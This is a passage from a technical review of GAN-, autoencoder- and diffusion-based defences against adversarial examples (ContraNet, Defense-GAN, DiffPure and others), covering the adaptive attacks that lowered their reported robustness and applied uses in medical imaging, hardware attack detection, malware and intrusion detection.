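ContraNet, introduced in *What You See is Not What the Network Infers* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2022), is closer to the approach of Wang and colleagues. It relies on the fact that an attacked image still looks like its true class even though the classifier assigns it to another. An encoder summarises the image's colours and textures, and the generator of a conditional GAN produces a new image from that summary and the predicted class. If the prediction is right, the new image should resemble the input. If an attack makes the classifier mistake a car for a horse, the generator should produce something like a horse in the colours of the car.

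Three tests then compare the drawing with the input, and ContraNet rejects the image if it fails any of them. The tests use a learned measure of similarity, a standard formula for structural similarity, and a discriminator that judges whether the drawing looks realistic. Training the learned measure required images attacked with PGD, so ContraNet, unlike MagNet, isn't independent of known attacks. It also needs about 17 times as much computation as the CIFAR-10 classifier it protected in the main experiments.

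Yang and colleagues argue that an informed attacker can get past ContraNet only by making the image resemble what the generator produces for the wrong class, and an image that truly looks like a horse is no longer an adversarial example. They call this "self-defeat" and illustrate it with attacked images that gradually take on the features of the target class. Qin and colleagues defended their capsule network in the same way. The argument is persuasive for large changes, but a change of 8/255, the usual budget, can hardly make a car look like a horse, so self-defeat probably accounts for few of the failures at that budget.

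ContraNet was tested against an attacker with access to the classifier, encoder, generator and all three similarity tests. The adaptive attacks below are versions of Orthogonal PGD, which was designed for systems that combine a classifier with a detector. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5%. The perturbation budget is 8/255, apparently also for the AutoAttack test, which aimed a standard collection of attacks at the classifier alone.

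| Classifier | Attack | Attacked images rejected or classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PGD, ignoring ContraNet | 91% |
| Ordinary | Adaptive, aimed at all of ContraNet's parts | 63% |
| Ordinary | Adaptive, aimed at the learned similarity measure only | 38% |
| Adversarially trained | AutoAttack, ignoring ContraNet | 85% |
| Adversarially trained | Adaptive, aimed at the learned similarity measure only | 90% |

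The 38% is a good result for a detector attached to an ordinary classifier. Yang and colleagues cite four earlier detectors that scored at or near 0% in the worst version of the same test. But the adversarially trained classifier resisted 57% of AutoAttack's attempts without a detector, so a defender who could have only one should choose that classifier.

The combination looks much stronger, and a claim that it stops 90% of attacks would not be absurd. The classifier gets 14.7% of clean images wrong, and ContraNet wrongly rejects about 5%. With the 10% of attacks that succeed, these errors add up to about 30%, so robust accuracy with detection is at least 70%. By Tramèr's theorem, this implies a slow classifier that is at least 70% accurate at 4/255, which is below the 79% that the best classifier of 2021 had already reached. Most of the detectors in Tramèr's audit failed this comparison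 with the best existing classifier.

In the last two rows of the table, however, the adaptive attack did worse than AutoAttack, which took no account of the detector. Tramèr and colleagues describe this as a warning sign. An attacker who knows about ContraNet could always ignore it and run AutoAttack, so the true figure for the combination is at most 85%, if the two tests used the same settings, and may be a good deal lower.

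### Developers' figures and outsiders' figures

Independent researchers have attacked MagNet, APE-GAN, the generative classifier and GAT, and each system did worse than its developers had reported. The developers themselves reported the adaptive results for ContraNet, Qin and colleagues' capsule network, Vacanti and Van Looveren's autoencoder, Wang and colleagues' discriminator, and Ghosh and colleagues' variational autoencoder. None of these systems is an AAE in the original sense.

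The 2020 review gives some idea of how far developers' good figures might fall. On CIFAR-10, its attacks lowered the figures by 13 percentage points for one defence that averages predictions over blended images, 18 or 19 for GAT, and about 50 for several others. These defences were not a random sample, but the reviewers chose them before knowing how the attacks would turn out and reported every result.

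Detectors are also harder to retest than classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues point out that automated tools such as AutoAttack can't be applied directly to many systems that reject inputs, and that even on ordinary classifiers these tools sometimes miss attacks that a person would find. Orthogonal PGD partly solves this problem for detectors, but whoever runs it still has to decide which part of the system to attack. For ContraNet with an ordinary classifier, that decision alone changed the result from 63% to 38%.

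## Experiments that repair inputs instead of rejecting them

When a detector rejects an input, the user gets no answer. Purification avoids this by repairing the input, as MagNet's reformer does with an autoencoder. A GAN seems suited to this because its generator has learned to produce only images like the clean training data, so it should be unable to reproduce the attacker's changes.

### Searching for the nearest generated image

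*Defense-GAN* trains a Wasserstein GAN on clean images and uses its generator $G$ to classify an image $x$ as follows:

1. Draw a random code $z$ and generate the image $G(z)$.
2. Adjust $z$ by gradient descent to bring $G(z)$ closer to $x$, and repeat this for $L$ steps.
3. Run the same search from $R$ different random codes, because a single search can get stuck, and keep the code whose image is closest to $x$.
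4. Give that generated image to the classifier $C$ in place of $x$.

In symbols, the system returns

$$C(G(z^*)), \qquad z^* \approx \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

If the generator could reproduce every clean image and the search always found the right code, the repair would not reduce the classifier's accuracy. Otherwise, the classifier receives an image that may lack features it needs or even show a different digit. The developers' tests on handwritten digits show how much the repair depends on the search. These tests used FGSM attacks that were computed on a substitute classifier and changed each pixel by at most 0.3.

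| Steps | Starting codes | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on attacked digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 70% | 53% |
| 100 | 20 | 99.7% | 95% |
| 25 | 10 | 93% | 80% |
| 400 | 10 | 99% | 93% |
| 1,600 | 10 | 99.6% | 91% |

A longer search reproduces clean digits better, but eventually it also starts to reproduce the attack. The developers acknowledge that it may be hard to choose the number of search steps, $L$, and the number of starting codes, $R$, without knowing the attack. Clothing is harder to generate than digits. With 100 steps and 10 starting codes, a classifier trained on the original clothing pictures correctly classified only 82% of the clean pictures after they were repaired.

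The main claim in 2018 was about attackers who know both the classifier and the defence. Under three attacks on four digit classifiers, accuracy was 91.6% to 98.9% with the defence and 1.7% to 33% without it. The developers argued that such attacks are difficult because the attacker has to calculate a gradient through all 200 steps of the search.

Their own results suggest that this difficulty was misleading. On clothing, one protected classifier kept 88% accuracy under FGSM when the attacker knew everything, but only 59% or 48%, depending on the substitute model the attacker used, when the attacker knew neither the classifier nor the defence. An attacker who knows everything can also build a substitute, so the classifier's true accuracy against that attacker is at most 48%.

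### How Defense-GAN fell from 55% to 3%

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that attacks failed because the gradient was useless, even though adversarial examples still existed. One sign of this is that an attack works better when the attacker knows less, as in the clothing results.

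Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker estimate gradients through a repair step. The attacker runs the defence normally but calculates the gradient as if the repair had left the image unchanged. The gradient is slightly wrong, but a good repair changes an image only a little, so the error is often small enough to ignore. BPDA reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, which purifies images with a different kind of generative model, from a claimed 46% to 9% on CIFAR-10.

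For Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues first looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own images, by solving

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

Here $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong, and $c$ sets its weight. The search always succeeded, and the average change was only about 1.4 times that needed to fool an unprotected classifier. A perfect repair step would return these images unchanged, so a perfect version of Defense-GAN would have no robustness against them. Defense-GAN's actual repair step is imperfect and changes the images, which made this attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, reduced accuracy to 55%.

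That result covers only handwritten digits, because the developers had not claimed that Defense-GAN was secure on CIFAR-10. The allowed change was also large enough that people may start to notice it on a digit, with a Euclidean length of about 4.0. But it was smaller than the FGSM change the developers had tested, which altered every pixel by 0.3 and had a length of 8.4.

The other 55% depended on an inaccurate search, which is a poor basis for a defence. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017), in a 2019 revision, described an attack that cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% with the same limit on the change. This attack also searched among the generator's images, but it added random noise to each candidate and averaged the classifier's loss over 100 noisy copies, so it could still work if the defence settled on a slightly different code.

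Athalye and colleagues had run the defence with 20,000 search steps and 20 starting codes, compared with the developers' 200 steps and 10 codes. When Jalal and colleagues used the developers' settings, accuracy was 5%, so the longer search does not explain the defence's failure.

### Using the generator for training instead

The defence that Jalal and colleagues recommend changes how the classifier is trained instead of repairing its inputs. During training, they search for two codes whose images are nearly identical but classified differently, then train the classifier to treat both images the same way. They alternate this with ordinary adversarial training. Searching over codes is easier than searching over pixels because codes contain far fewer numbers, and it produces examples not tied to any one training image.

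On digits, with changes of Euclidean length up to 1.5, their classifier was 96.3% accurate under PGD, compared with 91.9% for the best earlier method they tested. With changes up to 2.5, it was still 95.2% accurate, while the two earlier methods fell to 76% and 70%. The generator in this experiment was the decoder of a variational autoencoder, not a GAN.

The second result is surprisingly good. The classifier had trained only against changes up to 1.5, yet raising the limit by two-thirds lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point. Athalye and colleagues also list such a small drop as a possible sign of obfuscated gradients, because a much larger limit should clearly help the attacker. The reported tests use only PGD, so stronger attacks may lower both figures.

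The method also needs a generator whose images are close to real ones. Otherwise, the classifier trains against differences that don't matter for real images. Jalal and colleagues found that too many generated pairs could make the classifier overfit to the generator's artefacts and classify real digits no better than chance. Training helped but did not solve the problem on photographs of faces, where it reduced the share of generated pairs that changed the predicted gender from 57% to 22%.

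### Adding the discriminator's score

Defense-GAN discards the discriminator after training. Cowboy, the system that Santhanam and Grnarova also used for detection, keeps it and searches for a code that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 - \log D(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the repaired image close to the input, and the second favours images that the discriminator classifies as real. The setting $\sigma$ determines the weight of each term. The table compares this search with Defense-GAN's. The basic iterative method repeats FGSM in small steps within the budget, and the momentum method is a variant of the basic iterative method.

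| Attack | Digits: no repair | Digits: Defense-GAN | Digits: Cowboy | CIFAR-10: no repair | CIFAR-10: Defense-GAN | CIFAR-10: Cowboy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 74% | 78% | 30% | 42% | 53% |
| PGD | 2% | 74% | 81% | 6% | 47% | 53% |
| Basic iterative method | 2% | 12% | 15% | 20% | 38% | 47% |
| Momentum method | 3% | 32% | 45% | 21% | 35% | 43% |

The discriminator's score helps a little. Over all the datasets and attacks in the comparison, it added between 0 and 13 percentage points.

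The difference between PGD and the basic iterative method is much larger and harder to explain. The two attacks are very similar, and both reduced accuracy on digits to 2%, but Cowboy restored it to 81% in one case and 15% in the other. The attacks may have used different budgets or step sizes, which the main text doesn't give. The 81% is the best digit result from five attacks, all aimed at the classifier alone, and is weak evidence of how Cowboy would perform against a slightly different attack.

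Repair can also lower accuracy. Under a fifth attack, Cowboy's cleaning reduced accuracy on clothing images from 50% to 34%. Santhanam and Grnarova don't report accuracy on unattacked images after cleaning, which matters because Cowboy cleans every image its detector flags, including those it flags by mistake.

### Replacing the search with an encoder

Li and Ji (2018), in *Defense-VAE*, replaced the slow search with the encoder of a variational autoencoder, which finds a code in one pass. An ordinary autoencoder may rebuild the attack along with the image, so Li and Ji gave theirs an attacked image $\hat{x}$ and trained it to return the clean original $x$:

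$$\min \; -\mathbb{E}_{q(z|\hat{x})}[\log p(x|z)] + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|\hat{x}) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards rebuilding the clean image from the attacked image's code, and the second keeps the codes close to the prior. Each clean training image had 12 attacked versions, made using three attacks with four settings each.

Defense-VAE repaired 1,000 images in 9 seconds, while Defense-GAN took 442. Its advantage in accuracy is less clear. Averaged over the same three attacks on four classifiers, Defense-VAE reached 94.9% on digits and 79.2% on clothing, slightly below Defense-GAN's 97.4% and 82.6%. It overtook Defense-GAN on both datasets only after Li and Ji trained its autoencoder and the classifier further, as one system. But against FGSM attacks built on a substitute classifier, Defense-VAE reached 77% on clothing without this extra training, compared with 49% for Defense-GAN.

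Li and Ji's method is faster, but it gives up Defense-GAN's main selling point, which is needing no examples of attacks. When Li and Ji left the Carlini–Wagner attack out of training, accuracy on clothing images under that attack was 31% to 44%, depending on the classifier, compared with 74% to 87% when they trained on all three attacks. Adding DeepFool, an attack that produces similar patterns, to the reduced training set recovered most of the lost accuracy, but a defender can't count on having examples of an attack similar to the next one.

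On CIFAR-10 the average accuracy was 44%, or 50% after the joint training, while the unprotected classifiers averaged 79% on clean images. Li and Ji describe no attack on the encoder and classifier together. Their encoder is an ordinary network that lets gradients through, as are the repair networks in MagNet and APE-GAN. Carlini and Wagner defeated both of those defenses by attacking the repair network and classifier together.

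### Purification with diffusion models

Later purifiers mostly use diffusion models, which create images by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known one, DiffPure. It first mixes the attacked image $x_a$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\; x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\; \varepsilon$$

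As $t^*$ increases, $\alpha$ falls and the mixture contains more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier receives the result. The noise is meant to hide the attacker's small changes but leave the overall shapes visible, so that the model can use them to fill in natural-looking detail.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike. The theorem doesn't say how much noise is enough, and too much removes the content as well. They also bound the distance between the repaired image $\hat{x}$ and the clean one:

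$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \leq \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\; C_\delta + \gamma(t^*)\, C_s$$

Here $\delta$ is the attack, $\gamma$ grows with the amount of noise, and $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ don't depend on that amount. The bound is smallest when $t^*$ is zero, meaning no repair. It explains why too much noise does harm, but it doesn't show that any repair helps, so the case for DiffPure rests on experiments.

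In early results on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, DiffPure classified 70.6% of attacked images and 89.0% of clean ones correctly. The best adversarially trained classifier with the same design and no extra data classified 65.2% of attacked images correctly. Nie and colleagues also compared purifiers on a classifier that detects whether a person is wearing glasses, with an attack budget of 16/255.

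| Purifier | Clean faces | Attacked faces |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 99.4% | 0% |
| GAN, searching for the code | 97.8% | 11% |
| GAN, encoder followed by a search | 99.4% | 26% |
| GAN, encoder only | 94.0% | 75% |
| Diffusion | 93.8% | 91% |

The purifiers that preserved clean faces best were among the worst under attack, probably because they also preserved the adversarial perturbation. The GAN that searches for a latent code, which is the purifier closest to Defense-GAN, did badly even though the faces are easy for a generator to produce.

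This comparison probably overstates diffusion's robustness, because the attack was a version of BPDA. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA assumes the repair step changes the image little, which is roughly true of blurring or JPEG compression. Diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, so the approximate gradient no longer describes what they do.

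### Lower figures from stronger tests

For the 70.6% figure, Nie and colleagues used the whole system's gradient, which they calculated by solving a second equation instead of storing every denoising step. This saves memory and is exact in theory, but in practice the gradient's accuracy depends on a numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead approximated the purifier with fewer denoising steps and calculated the gradient directly through those steps. They ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged the gradient over 20 random runs at each step.

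| Purifier, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81% | 47% |
| GDMP, also diffusion | 76% | 24% |
| ADP, closely related to diffusion | 67% | 33% |
| DISCO, not diffusion | 47% | 0% |

The choice of attack was important as well as the gradient. AutoAttack left DiffPure at 64%, 17 points above the result with PGD.

Other researchers confirmed the drop. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purifier, measured 45.8% for DiffPure. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), using exact gradients, also found that DiffPure and GDMP do worse than their developers claimed. DiffPure no longer has an advantage over adversarial training, which scored 65.2% in the DiffPure developers' own comparison. DiffPure's roughly 46% is still much better than Defense-GAN's 3%, and on a harder dataset, though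 the two tests measure the budget differently.

Testing has improved since then. *NADD* (2026) tests its purifier with Lee and Kim's approach, and *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses the same 200 steps and 20 random runs. When the attack can change each pixel only by a limited amount, AMRM-Pure correctly classifies 55.9% of attacked house numbers, compared with 47.9% for ADBM. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, it correctly classifies 29.9% of attacked images at best. These are the strongest results its developers found among purifiers.

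Even these figures may be too high. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes purifiers as especially vulnerable when the attacker calculates gradients accurately, and notes that randomness and limited memory still make accurate calculation difficult. DiffPure's 46% may not be final either, since *TARO* (2026), another diffusion purifier, cites a further re-examination, *DiffBreak* by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025).

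Repairs that need less computation also fail when the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested such repairs on web-shop pages that AI agents read. JPEG compression gave 40% accuracy when the attacker didn't know about it, but only 8% when the attacker did. With added random noise, accuracy fell from 40% to 12%. The test with informed attackers covered only 60 pages, but the drops are too large to be due to chance.

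### Repair compared with rejection

Unlike a detector, a purifier that treats every input can turn the classifier's right answers into wrong ones. With DiffPure, the classifier misclassified 11% of clean CIFAR-10 images at the main setting and 9% with less noise. The amount of noise works somewhat like a detector's threshold. In ADBM's tests of DiffPure, more noise kept raising robustness and lowering clean accuracy. Nie and colleagues found that with enough noise robustness falls too, so a defender can gain only a limited amount of it by giving up clean accuracy.

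Repairing an input usually takes far more computing time than rejecting it. A GAN discriminator needs one pass through a network, while Defense-GAN needs hundreds of gradient steps and a diffusion purifier can need several hundred denoising steps. Nie and colleagues consider DiffPure too slow for real-time use, and *Keep It Real* (2025) calls the amount of computation in diffusion defences a major drawback. The same paper warns that a defence is not robust just because its gradient is hard to calculate. Long computing times also discourage testing. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) left one rival defence out of its adaptive tests because each use takes three diffusion passes.

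Unlike rejection, repair produces an answer. A detector's score counts rejections as successes, so the same score is worth more from a repair method. ContraNet with an ordinary classifier scored 38% in its worst test on CIFAR-10, including rejections. DiffPure scored about 46% at the same budget, counting only correct answers. The attacks were different, so the comparison is rough, but on this evidence repair is at least competitive with rejection. Both are well behind adversarial training, and Tramèr's theorem gives no reason to expect a large gap between repair and rejection.

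When repair fails, the user gets a wrong answer and no warning. With DiffPure, that would happen for more than half of the attacked images in Lee and Kim's test. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that purifiers rarely reverse an attack and mostly smooth or weaken it, so the user doesn't get the original image back either. The repaired image may be enough for a classifier, but not for a person who needs the details.

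A system can also use a detector to decide which inputs to repair, as Cowboy does with images and *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification* does with speech recordings. This leaves most clean inputs unchanged, but it also lets an attacker avoid the purifier by keeping the detector's score below the threshold.

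## Applied studies in medicine, malware and intrusion detection

Researchers have also tried these networks on hospital scans, malicious programs and network traffic. The best-documented tests are in medicine, but diseases, unlike attackers, don't deliberately evade detection, so those results apply only partly to security.

### Flagging unusual scans

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, introduced AnoGAN, which they believed to be the first use of a GAN for anomaly detection. They trained it on a million small patches from 270 scans of healthy retinas, so its generator learned to draw only healthy tissue. To score a new patch $x$, AnoGAN searches for the code $z^*$ whose image is most similar, much as Defense-GAN does, and then computes

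$$A(x) = 0.9 \sum |x - G(z^*)| + 0.1 \sum |f(x) - f(G(z^*))|$$

The first sum compares pixels, and the second compares $f$, the features from a middle layer of the discriminator. The test used 8,192 patches from 10 healthy and 10 diseased cases, and a patch counted as diseased if it had at least one pixel of retinal fluid.

| Score | AUROC | Diseased patches caught | Healthy patches wrongly flagged |
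|---|---|---|---|
| AnoGAN | 0.89 | 73% | 11% |
| AnoGAN with the discriminator's verdict in place of its features | 0.88 | 76% | 15% |
| Discriminator's verdict on the patch alone | 0.72 | 51% | 10% |
| Adversarial convolutional autoencoder | 0.73 | 70% | 33% |

The discriminator's output alone, the signal Santhanam and Grnarova used against attacks, missed half of the diseased patches. Most of AnoGAN's performance came from comparing pixels. The autoencoder in the last row also has a discriminator, but this discriminator apparently classifies reconstructed images instead of codes, so the model isn't an AAE in the original sense. Schlegl and colleagues found that the model adapted too much to anomalous images. They chose each threshold using the test results, so the error rates are somewhat optimistic.

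Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2022) ran a larger and more realistic test in *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection*. They trained a GAN with an added encoder on brain CT scans from 34,085 healthy people. Given a new scan, the system generates the closest normal-looking brain and scores how much the two differ. They tested it on 1,795 consecutive emergency patients at a different hospital, of whom 197 (11%) needed urgent or immediate treatment.

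The AUROC was 0.87. With a threshold set on other patients, the system caught 153 of the 197 emergencies and wrongly flagged 305 of the other 1,598 scans, so about one alarm in three was correct. With a lower threshold, it caught 96% of emergencies but wrongly flagged 53% of the other scans.

Two radiologists then read the scans in simulated queues of about 23, with and without the system moving flagged scans to the front. The median wait for an emergency scan fell from 422.5 seconds to 70.5. This drop probably overstates the benefit. Without the system, emergency scans waited 437 seconds on average and the others 335, although a random order should have given both about 346. From a baseline of 346 seconds, the average emergency wait fell by about 199 seconds instead of 289. The 44 emergencies that the system missed typically waited 71 seconds longer than they would have without it.

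Attacks are a harder problem for this method than haemorrhages. Emergencies made up 11% of these scans, whereas attacks may be so rare that nearly all alarms are false. Radiologists also read every scan eventually, so the system's errors change only the order in which scans are read. Lee and colleagues smooth the difference between the two images with a 17-pixel median filter and ignore anything below a small density threshold. This suits large lesions, but it would probably also erase a faint adversarial perturbation scattered over the image. An attacker can also search for a perturbation that the generator reproduces, which would make it harder to detect.

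GANs are still used for this task. Walluscheck, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Generative adversarial network–based reconstruction of healthy anatomy for anomaly detection*, used one to rebuild healthy anatomy in brain CT scans, and compared two ways of finding the code for a scan, a trained encoder and a search. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025), in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, tested six detectors on brain MRI. The best two were related to diffusion models, but none of the six was a GAN. The overlap between the flagged area and the real lesion ranged from about 0.03 to 0.65 across methods and types of lesion, where 1 is perfect. All six detectors raised more false alarms in older people and in men. Adding healthy scans to the training data helped only modestly.

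*MIRTO* (2026), a proposal for better testing of such methods, describes the known tendency of diffusion models either to copy the anomaly or to invent healthy tissue that differs from the patient's own. It also notes that a simple autoencoder trained to remove coarse noise can compete with far more complex models.

### A GAN that trains a hardware detector

Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues (2022) introduced *EVAX*, which detects attacks such as Spectre and Rowhammer. In these attacks, a malicious program exploits the design of a processor or memory chip to read secrets or corrupt data.

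A processor has counters that record internal events, such as memory reads that it started and then cancelled. EVAX multiplies 145 of these counts by fixed weights, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. The calculation is simple enough to run in hardware while an attack is under way. An alarm switches on protections that would slow the computer down too much if they ran all the time.

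The GAN supplies training data for this detector. Its generator, a deep network, receives random noise and the name of an attack type, and produces an invented set of 145 counts. Its discriminator, a single-layer network like the detector, predicts whether a set of counts is real and matches its label. After training, the generator produced about 257,000 attack samples and 70,000 harmless ones, and the detector trained on these and the real data. Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues emphasise that the discriminator can't serve as the detector, because it has learned to tell real samples from generated ones, not attacks from harmless samples.

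EVAX outperformed PerSpectron, an earlier detector of the same simple type. On 1.2 million samples from tools that automatically produce new attack variants, EVAX had an AUROC of 0.985 and PerSpectron 0.797. With whole attacks left out of training, EVAX still caught 98% of Medusa and 97% of FlushConflict, while PerSpectron caught 38% and 63%. Three other attacks leaked data before EVAX detected them. All these tests used the same counters, 12 of which came from analysing the trained generator, so the attacks left out may still have influenced the design.

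One protection that slows programs by 74% when always on slowed them by only 3.46% with EVAX. This is hard to reconcile with the false alarm rate of about 3.4 per million instructions, because each alarm kept the protection on for a million instructions. If false alarms came at random, the protection would be on about 97% of the time. The 3.46% figure is possible only if the false alarms were tightly clustered, or if it comes from one of the shorter protection periods that the researchers also tried.

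The EVAX researchers assume an attacker who can practise on a similar detector, but the evasive attacks they describe came from general-purpose tools or were designed to evade PerSpectron, so none was adapted to EVAX. They argue that adaptive attacks should be difficult because many of these attacks have only a very short time to read a secret, and the extra instructions needed to disguise an attack may make it too slow to work. Image attackers face no such limit, so EVAX might hold up better than image detectors did, but the tests ran on a simulated processor and did not settle this.

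### Android malware

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, attacked eight Android malware classifiers, five of which had a separate detector for adversarial examples. None of the detectors was a GAN or an AAE, but the study tests the same general strategy of adding a detector to a classifier. They described each app by 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a certain permission. Their new attack is designed to change as few of these features as possible.

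The table shows the share of malicious apps that went undetected when the system treated every flagged app as malware. The false positive rates come from tests without any attack.

| Defence | False positives | Fixed attack, no limit | Adaptive attack, up to 10 changes | Adaptive attack, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | – | 95% | 100% |
| Extra class for adversarial examples | 6.2% | 61% | 97% | 100% |
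| Density of the classifier's hidden features | 5.5% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| Analysis of all hidden layers | 4.3% | 94% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate detector network | 10.6% | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks, no detector | 9.6% | – | 23% | 97% |
| Adversarially trained classifier and detector (PAD-SMA) | 10.4% | 3% | 36% | 95% |

Without adversarial training, the detectors gave almost no extra protection against an attacker who knew about them, and three of the four also failed against an attacker who didn't. PAD-SMA stopped 97% of fixed attacks, and its accuracy had stayed above 83% in earlier tests with 15 attacks, but the new attack evaded it 95% of the time. When the attacker could make at most 10 changes, the adversarially trained classifier did better without a detector than PAD-SMA did, much as ordinary adversarial training did slightly better than GAT on images.

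The unlimited column matters more for apps than for photographs, because nobody looks at an app's feature list. An attacker can change as many features as they like, provided the app still works. However, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi altered the feature lists and relied on an approximate method for turning them back into apps, so some of these attacks may not work in practice.

The paper did not test purification. Its survey of earlier work mentions a variational autoencoder that detects adversarial malware by reconstruction error and a denoising autoencoder meant to weaken the attack. The paper notes that such methods often perform poorly against adaptive attacks.

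### Network intrusion

*Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reviews 289 publications on GANs in cyber defence, and its current version covers work up to June 2026. In 200 of them the GAN mainly helps detect threats, and in 44 it mainly generates extra training data. These two roles are easy to confuse because both kinds of paper report how well a "GAN-based" system detects attacks.

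Some systems use a GAN only to generate training data, and an ordinary classifier detects attacks once the system is live. EVAX works this way, and *GMA-SAWGAN-GP* (2026) also generates data to improve intrusion detection. Good results show that the extra samples were useful, but they are not evidence that a discriminator can recognise an attack. A fair test also has to compare the GAN with simpler ways of compensating for rare attack types, and use only real traffic in the test set.

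*Integration of AI in Cybersecurity* (2026), a review, describes two systems in which the discriminator is the filter and scores live traffic itself. One, MAD-GAN, learns from sequences of measurements and combines the discriminator's score with the generator's reconstruction error. It outperformed other methods on two datasets from water-supply test facilities. The other trains a separate GAN for each type of attack, then feeds their outputs to a final discriminator that labels traffic as an attack or harmless. Like AEGIS, it needs labelled attacks, so its results can't show that a model of normal traffic is enough to catch a new attack.

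A GAN can also generate attacks for testing a defence. In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), the generator learns to produce malicious traffic that the discriminator classifies as harmless. The discriminator learns from real harmless traffic, the generated samples and the outputs of a voting classifier. A stronger discriminator here mainly serves to make the generated attacks more convincing.

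The experiments in this field are often hard to interpret. Of the 231 original experiments that Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues examined, only 13.4% included tests with part of the system removed, and only 6.9% included repeated runs. Of the 200 detection papers, 179 did not focus mainly on a specific threat. None of 150 candidate comparisons across studies matched in both data split and data preparation, so the review gives no estimate of the average benefit.

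### Systems in real use

There seems to be no public record of false alarm rates, costs or incidents from a GAN or AAE detector in daily use. None of the 289 publications in the review by Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues demonstrates sustained operation, and 131 are offline proofs of concept. The review covers only peer-reviewed work, though, and the reviewers could not obtain the full text of 410 of the 718 reports they sought. Companies may also run such detectors without publishing anything about them.

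Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr (2024), in *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion*, list the likely effects of frequent false alarms, including tired analysts, wasted resources and interrupted services. They also note a shortage of real attack data, which makes it hard to estimate from laboratory tests how a detector would perform in practice.

Tests on laboratory datasets also fail to show how well a detector works when the data change. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi split apps from 2011 to 2018 at random, so a classifier could train on apps from 2018 and be tested on older ones, whereas a deployed system has to judge apps newer than those it trained on. Changes that aren't attacks can also cause errors. In the brain MRI comparison, false alarms were most common on scans from weaker machines, which were rare in the training data. An operator can retrain a detector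 as traffic changes, but recent traffic may include intrusions that nobody noticed or samples that an attacker planted. The autoencoder of Beggel and colleagues learned to reconstruct this kind of contamination.

A fixed test set also doesn't measure what happens when an attacker tries repeatedly. If a detector catches 99% of attacks and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can learn from each rejection and adjust the next attempt. The defender can respond too, for example by blocking a sender after the first alarm, and a fixed test set doesn't measure that effect either.
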